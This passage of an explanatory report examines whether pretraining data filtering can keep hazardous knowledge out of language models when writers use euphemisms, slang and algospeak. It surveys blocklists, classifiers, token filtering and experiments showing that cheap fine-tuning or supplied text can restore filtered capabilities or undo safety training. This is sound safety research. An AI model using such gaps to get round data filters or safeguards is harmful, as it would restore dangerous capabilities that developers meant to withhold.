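# Can filtering pretraining data remove hazards that people write about in code?

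## How training data is filtered and how people hide meaning

Developers filter pretraining data by removing selected text before they train a language model, so that the model does not learn from it. They remove many kinds of text, from pornography and abuse to papers on dangerous viruses. Filtering works only to the extent that the filter can recognise such text. People who write about drugs, sex, self-harm, gambling, hatred or banned politics often have good reason to make their writing hard to recognise, and they have developed many euphemisms, puns and respellings to do so.

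The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model, a program that predicts text, in stages. They first collect and clean a corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the internet. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word in that text. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The result is a base model. In a later stage, post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

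A base model's weights start out as random numbers, so whatever it learns about chemistry or slang in pretraining comes from the corpus. If thousands of pages mention a fact, the model has to encode it in some form to predict those pages well. The model can't learn a fact during pretraining if the corpus contains neither the fact nor anything that implies it.

### Why developers filter before training

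Training a model to refuse mainly changes how it responds to requests and leaves most of what it learned in place. A company that runs the model on its own servers can partly manage this risk by screening questions and answers and closing the accounts of people who misuse the system. If a developer publishes the weights, however, anyone can download the model and run it unobserved.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, and an attacker can even get the model to write the examples. The developer cannot recall copies of the weights once other people have them. Trying to make the trained model forget a capability does not help much either. In *Shaping capabilities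 with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) review attempts to do this and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

Filtering acts earlier, and as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can restore a capability that the model never acquired. An attacker can still teach the model from scratch, or give it a document and ask questions about it, but must first find the hazardous text. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), models that had never seen a body of text on dangerous biology withstood hostile fine-tuning far longer than models that the team had patched after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art method for keeping modified models benign, but warns that researchers do not yet understand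 which types of capability it works for.

### How a filter decides about a document

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a model that was small by commercial standards, and even that took about 410 million web documents. No team of people can read that many, so software has to decide which ones to remove.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that get a document removed or sent for closer review. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, describes a crude version that flags a sentence as toxic if it contains a single listed word. Building a blocklist for a technical subject takes more work. For *Deep Ignorance*, the team had a language model extract specialist terms from some 15,000 papers related to dangerous biology. They then counted how often each term occurred in those papers and in papers on general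 biology, and kept it only if at least 40 per cent of the occurrences were in the first group. That left 6,178 terms. Any document containing two or more of them was flagged as suspect, which amounted to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents.

This is string matching, which takes little computation even over an entire corpus. It doesn't account for what a document is about, so it may remove a news story on a vaccine for using two listed terms, and it misses dangerous information conveyed in other words.

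A classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as hazardous biology. Developers train it on examples labelled hazardous or harmless, and it learns the patterns of wording that go with each label so that it can score new documents. Because it weighs whole passages, it can in principle distinguish a laboratory protocol from a patient leaflet that shares its vocabulary. The developer then chooses a threshold and removes documents that score above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so they removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous.

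Developers can chain the two tools, using the blocklist to flag documents and the classifier to check the flagged ones. This saves a lot of computing, but a document without listed words never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier could have identified it as hazardous.

It is hard to tell how common each design is today. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to describe their filters in very general terms or not at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is fairly typical. It mentions automated filtering of "not safe for work" content and personal data, with filters for individual harms to come later, but gives no error rates in its account of the filtering.

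### Recall, precision and the threshold

Recall and precision describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the text it catches that is hazardous. The residue is the hazardous text that the filter misses and leaves in the corpus.

In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. With a high threshold, a classifier flags 1,000 documents, of which 800 are hazardous. Recall and precision are both 80 per cent, and 200 hazardous documents remain. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier flags 10,000 documents, including 980 of the hazardous ones. Recall rises to 98 per cent and precision falls to 9.8 per cent. Only 20 hazardous documents remain, but the filter also removes 9,020 harmless documents, less than 1 per cent of the corpus.

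Where hazardous text is rare, it is worth flagging some harmless documents to catch most of the hazardous ones, and researchers often do so. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in its tests, with a precision between 44 and 58 per cent. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), designed to miss as little writing about AI as possible, flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows that precision can be much lower, since a recheck of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severe confirmed the rating for 2.7 per cent of them.

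But a lower threshold catches only hazardous documents that score at least a little higher than most harmless ones. Suppose the same corpus holds another 500 hazardous documents, written in code, which the classifier scores like recipes or gossip. The filter still catches 980, but now out of 1,500, so its true recall is 65 per cent. The developer will still report 98 per cent, because recall can only be calculated on documents that somebody has already identified as hazardous. The figure of 500 is invented, and nobody can work out the real number from a filter's published recall.

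### Ways of hiding meaning

Coded language is wording chosen so that its intended readers recognize the meaning but a censor, moderator or filter does not. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the techniques into 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. A few broader categories are enough for this report.

A euphemism is an ordinary word or phrase used in place of one that would be blocked or frowned on. For example, people say "passed away" to mean "died", and some social media users write "spicy content" to mean pornography.

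In-group slang gives a word or number a meaning that members of a community know by convention, as with "420" for cannabis. Whether slang counts as code depends on the writer's intention. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, a study of Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) exclude jargon and dialect unless the writer has deliberately disguised the meaning. They dropped one promising candidate when it turned out to be a Beijing expression for pulling strings. The motive makes little difference to filtering, because a blocklist misses an unlisted word whether or not the writer meant to hide its meaning.

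Homophone substitution replaces a word with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. It is especially easy in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. The title of the study by Wan and colleagues comes from a typical case. The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly. *Bao* can mean "newspaper" and *chi* means "eat", so an unhappy diner on Google Maps writes "Newspaper eat", which a Chinese speaker can work out but the restaurant's owner probably cannot.

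Altered spelling keeps the word and changes its letters, as in "w33d" for weed.

A dog whistle is an expression with a harmless meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. For example, some American politicians have used "states' rights", which many people hear as a point about the constitution, to signal support for racial segregation.

Algospeak is coded wording that social media users adopt to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined. The best-known example is probably "unalive", for "kill" or "dead", which spread on the video platform TikTok. Users cannot see the moderation rules, so much of algospeak is based on guesses about what triggers moderation.

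These kinds overlap because some are named for a technique and others for a purpose. For example, "seggs", for sex, is an altered spelling by technique and algospeak by purpose. People also combine techniques, as in 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues marked in posts from TikTok and the microblogging site Bluesky.

Some coded terms are harder to filter than others. A developer can add "w33d" to a blocklist and lose almost no unrelated text, since the string has hardly any other use. But blocking "accountant", which some TikTok users write for "sex worker", would also remove tax advice.

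People made these codes to get past state censors and platform moderators, or to keep a complaint from the person complained about. Some codes are older than the web, such as Polari, a slang that British gay men used to hide their conversation from hostile listeners. The writers were not thinking of AI developers, and most could not have been. A TikTok user disguises a word only enough to keep the post up, so whether the disguise also defeats a training-data filter depends on how closely that filter happens to resemble TikTok's moderation.

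Coded text is not necessarily hazardous. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that vulnerable people use the same techniques to protect themselves, and that how a writer hides a meaning does not show whether it is harmful. A filter that removed everything written in code would remove posts from self-harm support groups along with posts that encourage self-harm.

### What counts as a hazard

"Hazard" covers at least three things here, and the damage from a document the filter misses depends on which one it contains.

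Hazardous knowledge means precise facts or methods that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily. The danger is in the content, so a reader who gets the steps wrong or learns only half of them may have nothing usable.

In solicitation and trade text, people offer or look for something illicit. Examples include a dealer's advertisement, a request for a supplier, and an invitation to an unlicensed casino. Much of this text would give a stranger very little help in doing harm, because it was written to bring two parties together and the harm was in the deal itself. A model could presumably learn the vocabulary and style of the trade from it, which might help the model read or write such messages.

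Text that expresses a harmful attitude, such as abuse, contempt for a group or praise of self-starvation, may contain no method, but a model trained on enough of it may reproduce it. O'Brien and colleagues call this kind of tendency a propensity, as distinct from knowledge. A model with a harmful propensity tends to behave badly, for example by producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, regardless of what it knows.

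A page can belong under more than one of these headings. For example, a thread where users buy a drug may also explain how to make it.

To test directly whether filtering can keep a model from learning hazardous things when much of the writing about them is in code, researchers could remove the plain hazardous text from a corpus, leave the coded text in, train a model on what remains and measure what it has learned. No published experiment of this kind has been found, so any answer has to combine separate measurements of filters, writers and models, and infer the rest.

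One view is that filtering works even with imperfect labels, because a model that has lost most of the plain text on a subject cannot reconstruct the subject from what remains. Another is that too much coded language gets through the filter, and that the recall figures don't show it. A third is that the answer depends on the hazard, because a filter that works against precise knowledge may fail against trade or attitudes.

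## The case that filtering works despite imperfect labels

Researchers who favour filtering accept that no filter catches everything. A filter can mislabel many documents and still work if a model trained on only scattered pieces of a technical subject learns little of it. The way to judge a filter is to train a model on the filtered corpus and test the model.

Several teams have now filtered pretraining data to remove text on dangerous biology, weapons of mass destruction and medicine. Another team removed viral proteins from the training data of a biological model.

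### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge so that they could report the work openly. The stand-in combined 24,453 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the background knowledge that someone planning a biological attack would need. The blocklist came from the roughly 15,000 of these papers that the team used to build its filters.

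The blocklist passed 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents without further review because they contained too few listed terms. The team checked the rest with a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT that it had trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

The main experiments filtered mostly by simple string matching and made little use of the classifier. The paper's "strong filter" discards every document that the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" does the same during the main part of pretraining, which covers 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It uses the classifier only during annealing, a final stage of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-answering exercises. In that stage, the strong filter removed 9.36 per cent of the documents and the weak filter removed 4.96 per cent. Even a version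 that ran the classifier throughout added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The filtered and unfiltered models also had the same design, so any difference between them should come from the filtering.

Measuring that difference took care because a model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The team removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also used a second format that never shows the model the options together. The model separately assigns each answer a probability as a continuation of the question, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

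| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice (%) | Hazardous biology, options hidden (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak (classifier in annealing only) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden. In the multiple-choice format, they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests rather than knowledge of biology, but we can't tell from the scores. Filtering hardly changes general ability.

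That last result is surprising given how much harmless text the filters removed. The discarded annealing documents included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid and a programmers' discussion of how to disguise compiled code. In a less technical account of the work, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the experience had made them more inclined to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. If a developer can discard a tenth of the corpus and lose almost nothing, it can tolerate a filter that wrongly removes many harmless documents.

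The team did not measure how much hazardous text its filters missed in the real corpus, because that would have meant labelling an enormous number of documents. Instead, it inferred that the filters had caught enough from the fact that the models scored close to chance.

Testing the filtered models gives better evidence than a recall figure, because the models failed the test even though whatever the blocklist missed, in whatever wording, was still in the training data. But the test covers the same scientific literature that supplied the blocklist. It can show that the missed text did not teach the contents of those papers, but not whether it taught something outside the test. This gap is probably small for virology, but a test written in textbook language could miss much of what a model had learned about a subject that people discuss mostly in slang.

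### Putting the knowledge back

To test how long the filtered models would stay ignorant, the team fine-tuned them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. For comparison, it applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, a treatment after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. The treated model returned to its original score after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. The paper reports a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards.

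Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with biological weapons, undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

O'Brien and colleagues call the property tamper-resistance, and they do not expect it to survive an unlimited supply of good data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost only about 50 dollars in rented hardware. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. They point out that the WMDP collections and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and that assembling truly dangerous material could take rarer expertise.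 The protection is therefore strongest against someone who has the computing power but doesn't know which papers to look for.

A newer experiment gives a much less favourable result for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model of about one billion parameters on educational web pages after removing the documents with the most medical content, which held 20 per cent of the tokens. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

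That is about three thousand times less text than the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The two figures measure different skills, predicting the wording of medical papers and answering hard questions about viruses, and the models differ in size and training. Still, the 300 million figure comes from one model, one subject and one test, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a general property of filtering.

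Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, with help from a commercial model. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance because they had no stored knowledge of the subject. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

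Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. The paper adds that when a model can search for hazardous text, a person could usually run the same search without it. It also describes an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library for approved scientists.

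### How 2.9 points became 33 per cent

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 33 per cent. Accuracy was 33.7 per cent without filtering and 30.8 per cent with it, a difference of 2.9 percentage points.

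The larger figure comes from subtracting what guessing would achieve. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should score 25 per cent. The unfiltered model beat that by 8.7 points and the filtered model by 5.8. Since 5.8 is two-thirds of 8.7, the filter took away one-third of the model's lead over chance:

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

This is a reasonable way to count, because the first 25 points don't reflect any knowledge. But the unfiltered model's lead was small, so the percentage is sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as about 25 per cent or as high as about 41 per cent. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the lead on multiple-choice questions, though the questions and models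 were different. In Anthropic's experiment, the filtered model had no significant loss on tests of prose, code and general knowledge.

The team's process for choosing a filter is more informative about imperfect labels than its headline result. The team tried six classification methods, ranging from matching the names of hazardous things to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, whether a document broke a written set of rules. It had no labelled documents to test them on, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. It scored most of the classifiers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

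The team scanned the whole corpus with the small model because running the large one over all of it would have cost too much. It also tried a two-step version that used both models. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter, even though the large classifier's better test scores suggested that adding it would help, or at least do no harm.

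Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents in the test. The classifier scores ranked the filters wrongly, which supports judging filters by the models they produce. It also makes published recall figures harder to rely on. If moving from tidy synthetic answers to ordinary web pages changed the ranking, pages written in code might change it further. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they were about weapons. This check can confirm the filter's precision but can't show what it missed. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks for later work, so it is unknown whether their result would withstand them.

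### Filtering tokens instead of documents

All of these filters keep or discard whole documents. If a long travel article contains one paragraph on treating malaria, a medical filter has to either discard the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford argue that this matters because models can learn from short passages. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build, picked up basic French from occasional French passages in English training documents.

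Their alternative is to label each token. They chose to remove medicine because small models can learn enough of it for a test to detect the loss, and they tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. In the terms of research on forgetting, medicine was the forget domain and everything else the retain domain.

They tested two ways of handling tokens that the classifier marks as medical. With loss masking, training ignores the model's prediction error (the loss) on those tokens. The model is not trained to produce them, but it still uses them as context for predicting the words that follow. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model cannot use it as context either. This is stricter and leaves gaps in sentences.

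The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford made its training labels by finding features inside another language model that respond to medical text. The labels were noisy, and the trained classifier disagreed with them on about 11 per cent of tokens.

Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters and varying the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 per cent. When both methods reduced the models' medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less. A token filter can remove a paragraph about malaria and keep the rest of the article, so it can treat more text as medical without losing as much of the surrounding material.

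Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical papers. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict the papers equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute used by the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 of that used by the model trained with document filtering. They call these a 7,000-fold and a 30-fold compute slowdown.

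A 7,000-fold slowdown means that, on medical text, the largest filtered model performs like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, not that its answers are 7,000 times worse. The practical effects were still large. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When another model graded free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models' correctness scores were at most about a tenth of the unfiltered model's. One of them said that a bone cyst is a type of bacteria.

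The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Unfiltered models gained more from extra size than filtered ones did, even though larger models might be expected to learn more from the data the filters missed.

It is uncertain whether that trend continues in leading commercial models, which are far larger than any model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford suggest that it may reverse, with a sufficiently capable model learning a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* lists this as an open question, along with whether a model could work out hazardous facts from harmless documents that a filter correctly approved.

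Token filtering also held up better against fine-tuning than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after token filtering as after a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. For document filtering, the factor was only 1.5, much closer to Glarou and Jaggi's modest result than to the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The precision of the filtering seems to matter a good deal.

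Token-filtered models could also be controlled on medical questions, despite a worry that a model without medical knowledge might not recognise them. After training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model and still answered other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

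Label accuracy still matters. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, the filter quickly became less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough.

### A test with much cleaner labels

The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues comes closer to showing what filtering can do when labelling is not the main difficulty. It used protein language models, which train on amino-acid sequences much as other language models train on words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, and people don't disguise the sequences in it to evade moderators, so the team could remove viral proteins by looking them up. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins.

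The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the database. Models trained on filtered data were worse at predicting viral sequences but about as good on everything else.

As in Rathi and Radford's work, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predictions about viral mutations and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, the correlation increased by almost exactly the same amount with and without filtering.

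The study also offers evidence that a model needs direct exposure to a subject and can't fill the gap from related material. When the team removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families. They hadn't learned enough about viruses in general to make up for the missing sequences.

However, the decline varied by virus family. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it, while the largest model's predictions of mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked for every family.

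The main weakness of filtering was that fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost less than 80 dollars. The cost was three to six times higher at 3 billion parameters than at 650 million, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the removed sequences are public, so anyone can download them.

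Harmless data also restored some of the ability. Fine-tuning a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests, and 33 per cent on another. The Wikipedia text in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, perhaps because it was much further from the missing subject.

In the protein study, removing the data kept the models from acquiring much of the ability, and the effect did not fade as the models grew. This supports the case for filtering, but the study also weakens that case because, even with good labels, anyone with the data and a small budget could undo the protection.

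### What developers disclose

The main experiments supporting this case used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, apart from Anthropic's, whose size the company did not publish. Developers of larger models say they filter too, but give few details.

OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a safety document for its open-weight models of that name, reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks (2025)*, a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half.

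Anthropic's public statements are more general still. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods of cleaning and filtering data, and its Transparency Hub refers to several such methods for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is far more informative, but it was research and does not show which filter, if any, the company uses for the models it sells.

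O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no developer that reported filtering for safety had explained how it filtered, how much it removed and what difference this made. They attribute the missing details to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any commercial filter handles coded language.

The reuse of GPT-4o's filters is a small clue to how developers think about the problem. Reuse makes sense for virology, where technical terms usually keep their meaning for years, but it would be riskier for drug-market slang, which changes faster.

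### How the case answers the worry about codes

None of these teams set out to measure coded language, but their papers contain the beginnings of a reply that is fairly easy to extend.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and appears in only a small part of the corpus. Scientists who write about technical hazards use standard names because they want colleagues to find and repeat their work. The study's blocklist includes terms such as "paratope" and "metagenomic next-generation sequencing", which have no everyday equivalents. A writer could invent substitutes, but a reader who didn't know them couldn't follow the method.

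A filter also has many chances to catch a long technical document. If a laboratory protocol contains 20 terms from the blocklist and its author disguises 18 of them, the remaining two are enough to flag it. This is an inference from how the filter works, and it depends on length and vocabulary, since a two-line advertisement may contain only one word that reveals its subject.

The available tests do little to check whether a filter would catch coded text. The 98 per cent recall in *Deep Ignorance* was measured largely on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Because hazardous knowledge can also appear in other forms, the team had a language model turn papers into lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages. But the team instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology in the lectures. The rewrites tested whether the filter could handle a change of genre,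 while leaving visible the words that a coded text would hide.

A second reply is that filters will improve. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classification as a tractable engineering problem, and they don't think the errors of their own tools show an inherent limit to filtering. Rathi and Radford's work gives this view some support. They raised their classifier's F1 score on web pages from 0.81 to 0.89, partly by building it on a model trained on more relevant text. A developer could presumably improve a classifier for forums where people use slang in the same way.

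However, a better classifier would not help much if it ran only on pages flagged by a blocklist, because the blocklist would miss coded pages. The developer would have to run the classifier on all the data. Chen and colleagues did this with their small fine-tuned model, so it is evidently feasible for a large company. The harder problem is that some writers, unlike virologists, change their vocabulary to escape a filter.

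Finally, filtering does not have to work alone. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford recommend combining it with other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. For example, a company that screens requests to its own model may catch those that rely on something the model learned from coded text, though a developer that publishes the weights can't screen requests to copies that other people run.

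Glarou and Jaggi try to close that gap during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they use some of the documents that the filter removed for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. With this method, restoring medical performance in their largest model took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning instead of 100,000, and the model lost little performance elsewhere.

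The model also became worse at medical text and exam questions that were not used in the procedure, so suppression affected the subject and not only the particular documents. It might therefore weaken what a model learns from coded writing that a filter has missed, if the model has linked the code to the plain subject. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this, and a model that had learned a slang term without linking it to the subject might keep it.

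## The case that coded language leaves too much behind

A filter may catch nearly all the plain writing about a hazard and still leave much of the coded writing in the corpus, without the developer noticing. Researchers who study euphemisms, hate speech and search engines have supplied most of the parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People disguise what censors and moderators look for.
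2. They often use ordinary words to do it, so a blocklist must either miss the disguised text or delete innocent text along with it.
3. When outsiders learn a code, its users replace it.
4. Language models learn what words mean from the contexts in which they appear.
5. Therefore the residue is large, hard to see and still able to teach a model about the hazard.

The first, third and fourth statements are empirical, and so is the claim that codes borrow ordinary words. The blocklist's dilemma follows logically from these. But these premises aren't enough to support the conclusion, because they don't establish how much hazardous writing is in code or rule out a classifier that can recognise a code that isn't on a list.

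Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) come closest to making this argument about pretraining in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, though no author appears to have made it in full. They write that people use dog whistles to evade automated moderation, that the expressions keep changing, and that researchers outside the groups that use them may not know they exist. They also warn, in a single sentence, that dog whistles may do unseen harm by getting into pretraining data, but they did not train a model to test this.

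### Disguise, ordinary words and replacement

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, accept the first three premises. They write that when a platform bans a term, the people who used it notice and invent euphemisms. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, describe dog whistles similarly, as a device from American politics that social media users adopted partly to escape hate speech detection. Both teams treat evasion as background to their work on detecting it. There is little doubt that people evade filters, but the argument also requires that they do it often enough to matter in a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents.

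Zhu and colleagues give the examples of "pot", which can mean a container or marijuana, and "heater", which can mean an appliance or a gun. They call putting such words on a ban list "hopeless". Requiring two listed terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would keep most recipes that mention a pot, but it would also keep a short post about marijuana in which "pot" is the only listed term.

Existing filters pass some text they should remove and flag text they should keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. All four passed an advertisement in which a young woman addresses "a courteous, respectful man to whom I offer a very exclusive service". Two human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged in a sample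 of 500.

Filters also disproportionately delete innocent text from or about some groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the blocklist used for C4, a well-known training corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. A longer list of everyday words would probably make this worse.

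The audit by Stranisci and colleagues is weaker evidence about codes. The filters also passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets that named the drug outright, because their makers had designed them to catch abuse and sexual content. And the team chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5 per cent doesn't estimate the error rate across the web.

Zhu and colleagues write that a group whose euphemism is banned "need only invent another one". Mendelsohn and colleagues trace the use of one dog whistle, the name "Willie Horton", in the United States Congress. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Horton, a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. At first very conservative politicians used the name most, but critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist. More liberal speakers then began to use the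 name, and it stopped working as a dog whistle. Other expressions last much longer. For example, "property rights" has become steadily more associated with conservative speakers since the 1960s.

Replacement is also less of a problem for a developer than for a moderator. A moderator has to understand a post soon after it appears, but a pretraining corpus contains years of old text, and outsiders may have worked out many of its codes by the time the developer filters it. The newest codes would still get through, as would any that outsiders never noticed.

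### Whether the residue can teach

Zhu and colleagues blank out the name of a drug in several sentences to show how context can reveal a word's meaning. A sentence about six overdoses in seven hours leaves little doubt that the missing word names a drug, while "Why is it so hard to find" could end with almost anything. Language models train by predicting words from their context, so they could presumably learn a code from enough sentences like the first.

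If a passage reveals the meaning of a code to a model during training, a classifier could use the same clues to remove the passage. The argument that filtering leaves too much coded language behind therefore depends on the model being better than the classifier at working out codes. It probably is, because it can combine clues from every document in which a word occurs, while the classifier judges one document or passage at a time and is usually much smaller, to save money. This is an inference, and it would be weaker for a developer who pays for a large classifier.

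It is also unclear whether models learn codes from use alone. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, about dog whistles, it gave the hidden meaning of 80.3 per cent of them in at least one answer. But it may have learned those meanings from articles that explain dog whistles to outsiders. The team suggests an experiment that controls whether the training data includes such explanations, but leaves it to others.

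In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that even a small amount of harmful text left after filtering matters. Like Rathi and Radford, they worry that a capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a little mislabelled text. They also note that the low-compute filters developers use on large corpora miss harmful text that can only be understood in context.

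To test the effect of labelling errors, researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out Spanish text to keep the model from learning the language, but deliberately left some in. Even a small unfiltered share quickly made the model better at predicting Spanish.

This experiment supports the argument only in part. The Spanish stories were translations of the English ones, so they made up roughly half of the 1.2 billion tokens, and 1 per cent of them would be about 6 million tokens. Hazardous text is usually much rarer. The remaining Spanish was also the same kind of text the team removed and later tested, whereas a coded drug advertisement may contain none of the chemistry in the pages that a filter removes.

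The same team offers a possible remedy, which is to reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, let the labelled examples change only that part, and delete it after training. Unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed the reserved part, so deleting that part removed much of what the model had learned from the text. This suppressed Spanish better than filtering did at every error rate above zero, but it made the model somewhat worse at English. The method might work on coded text if the model processes it much like plain text on the same subject, but Shilov and colleagues did not test that.

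### A worked example

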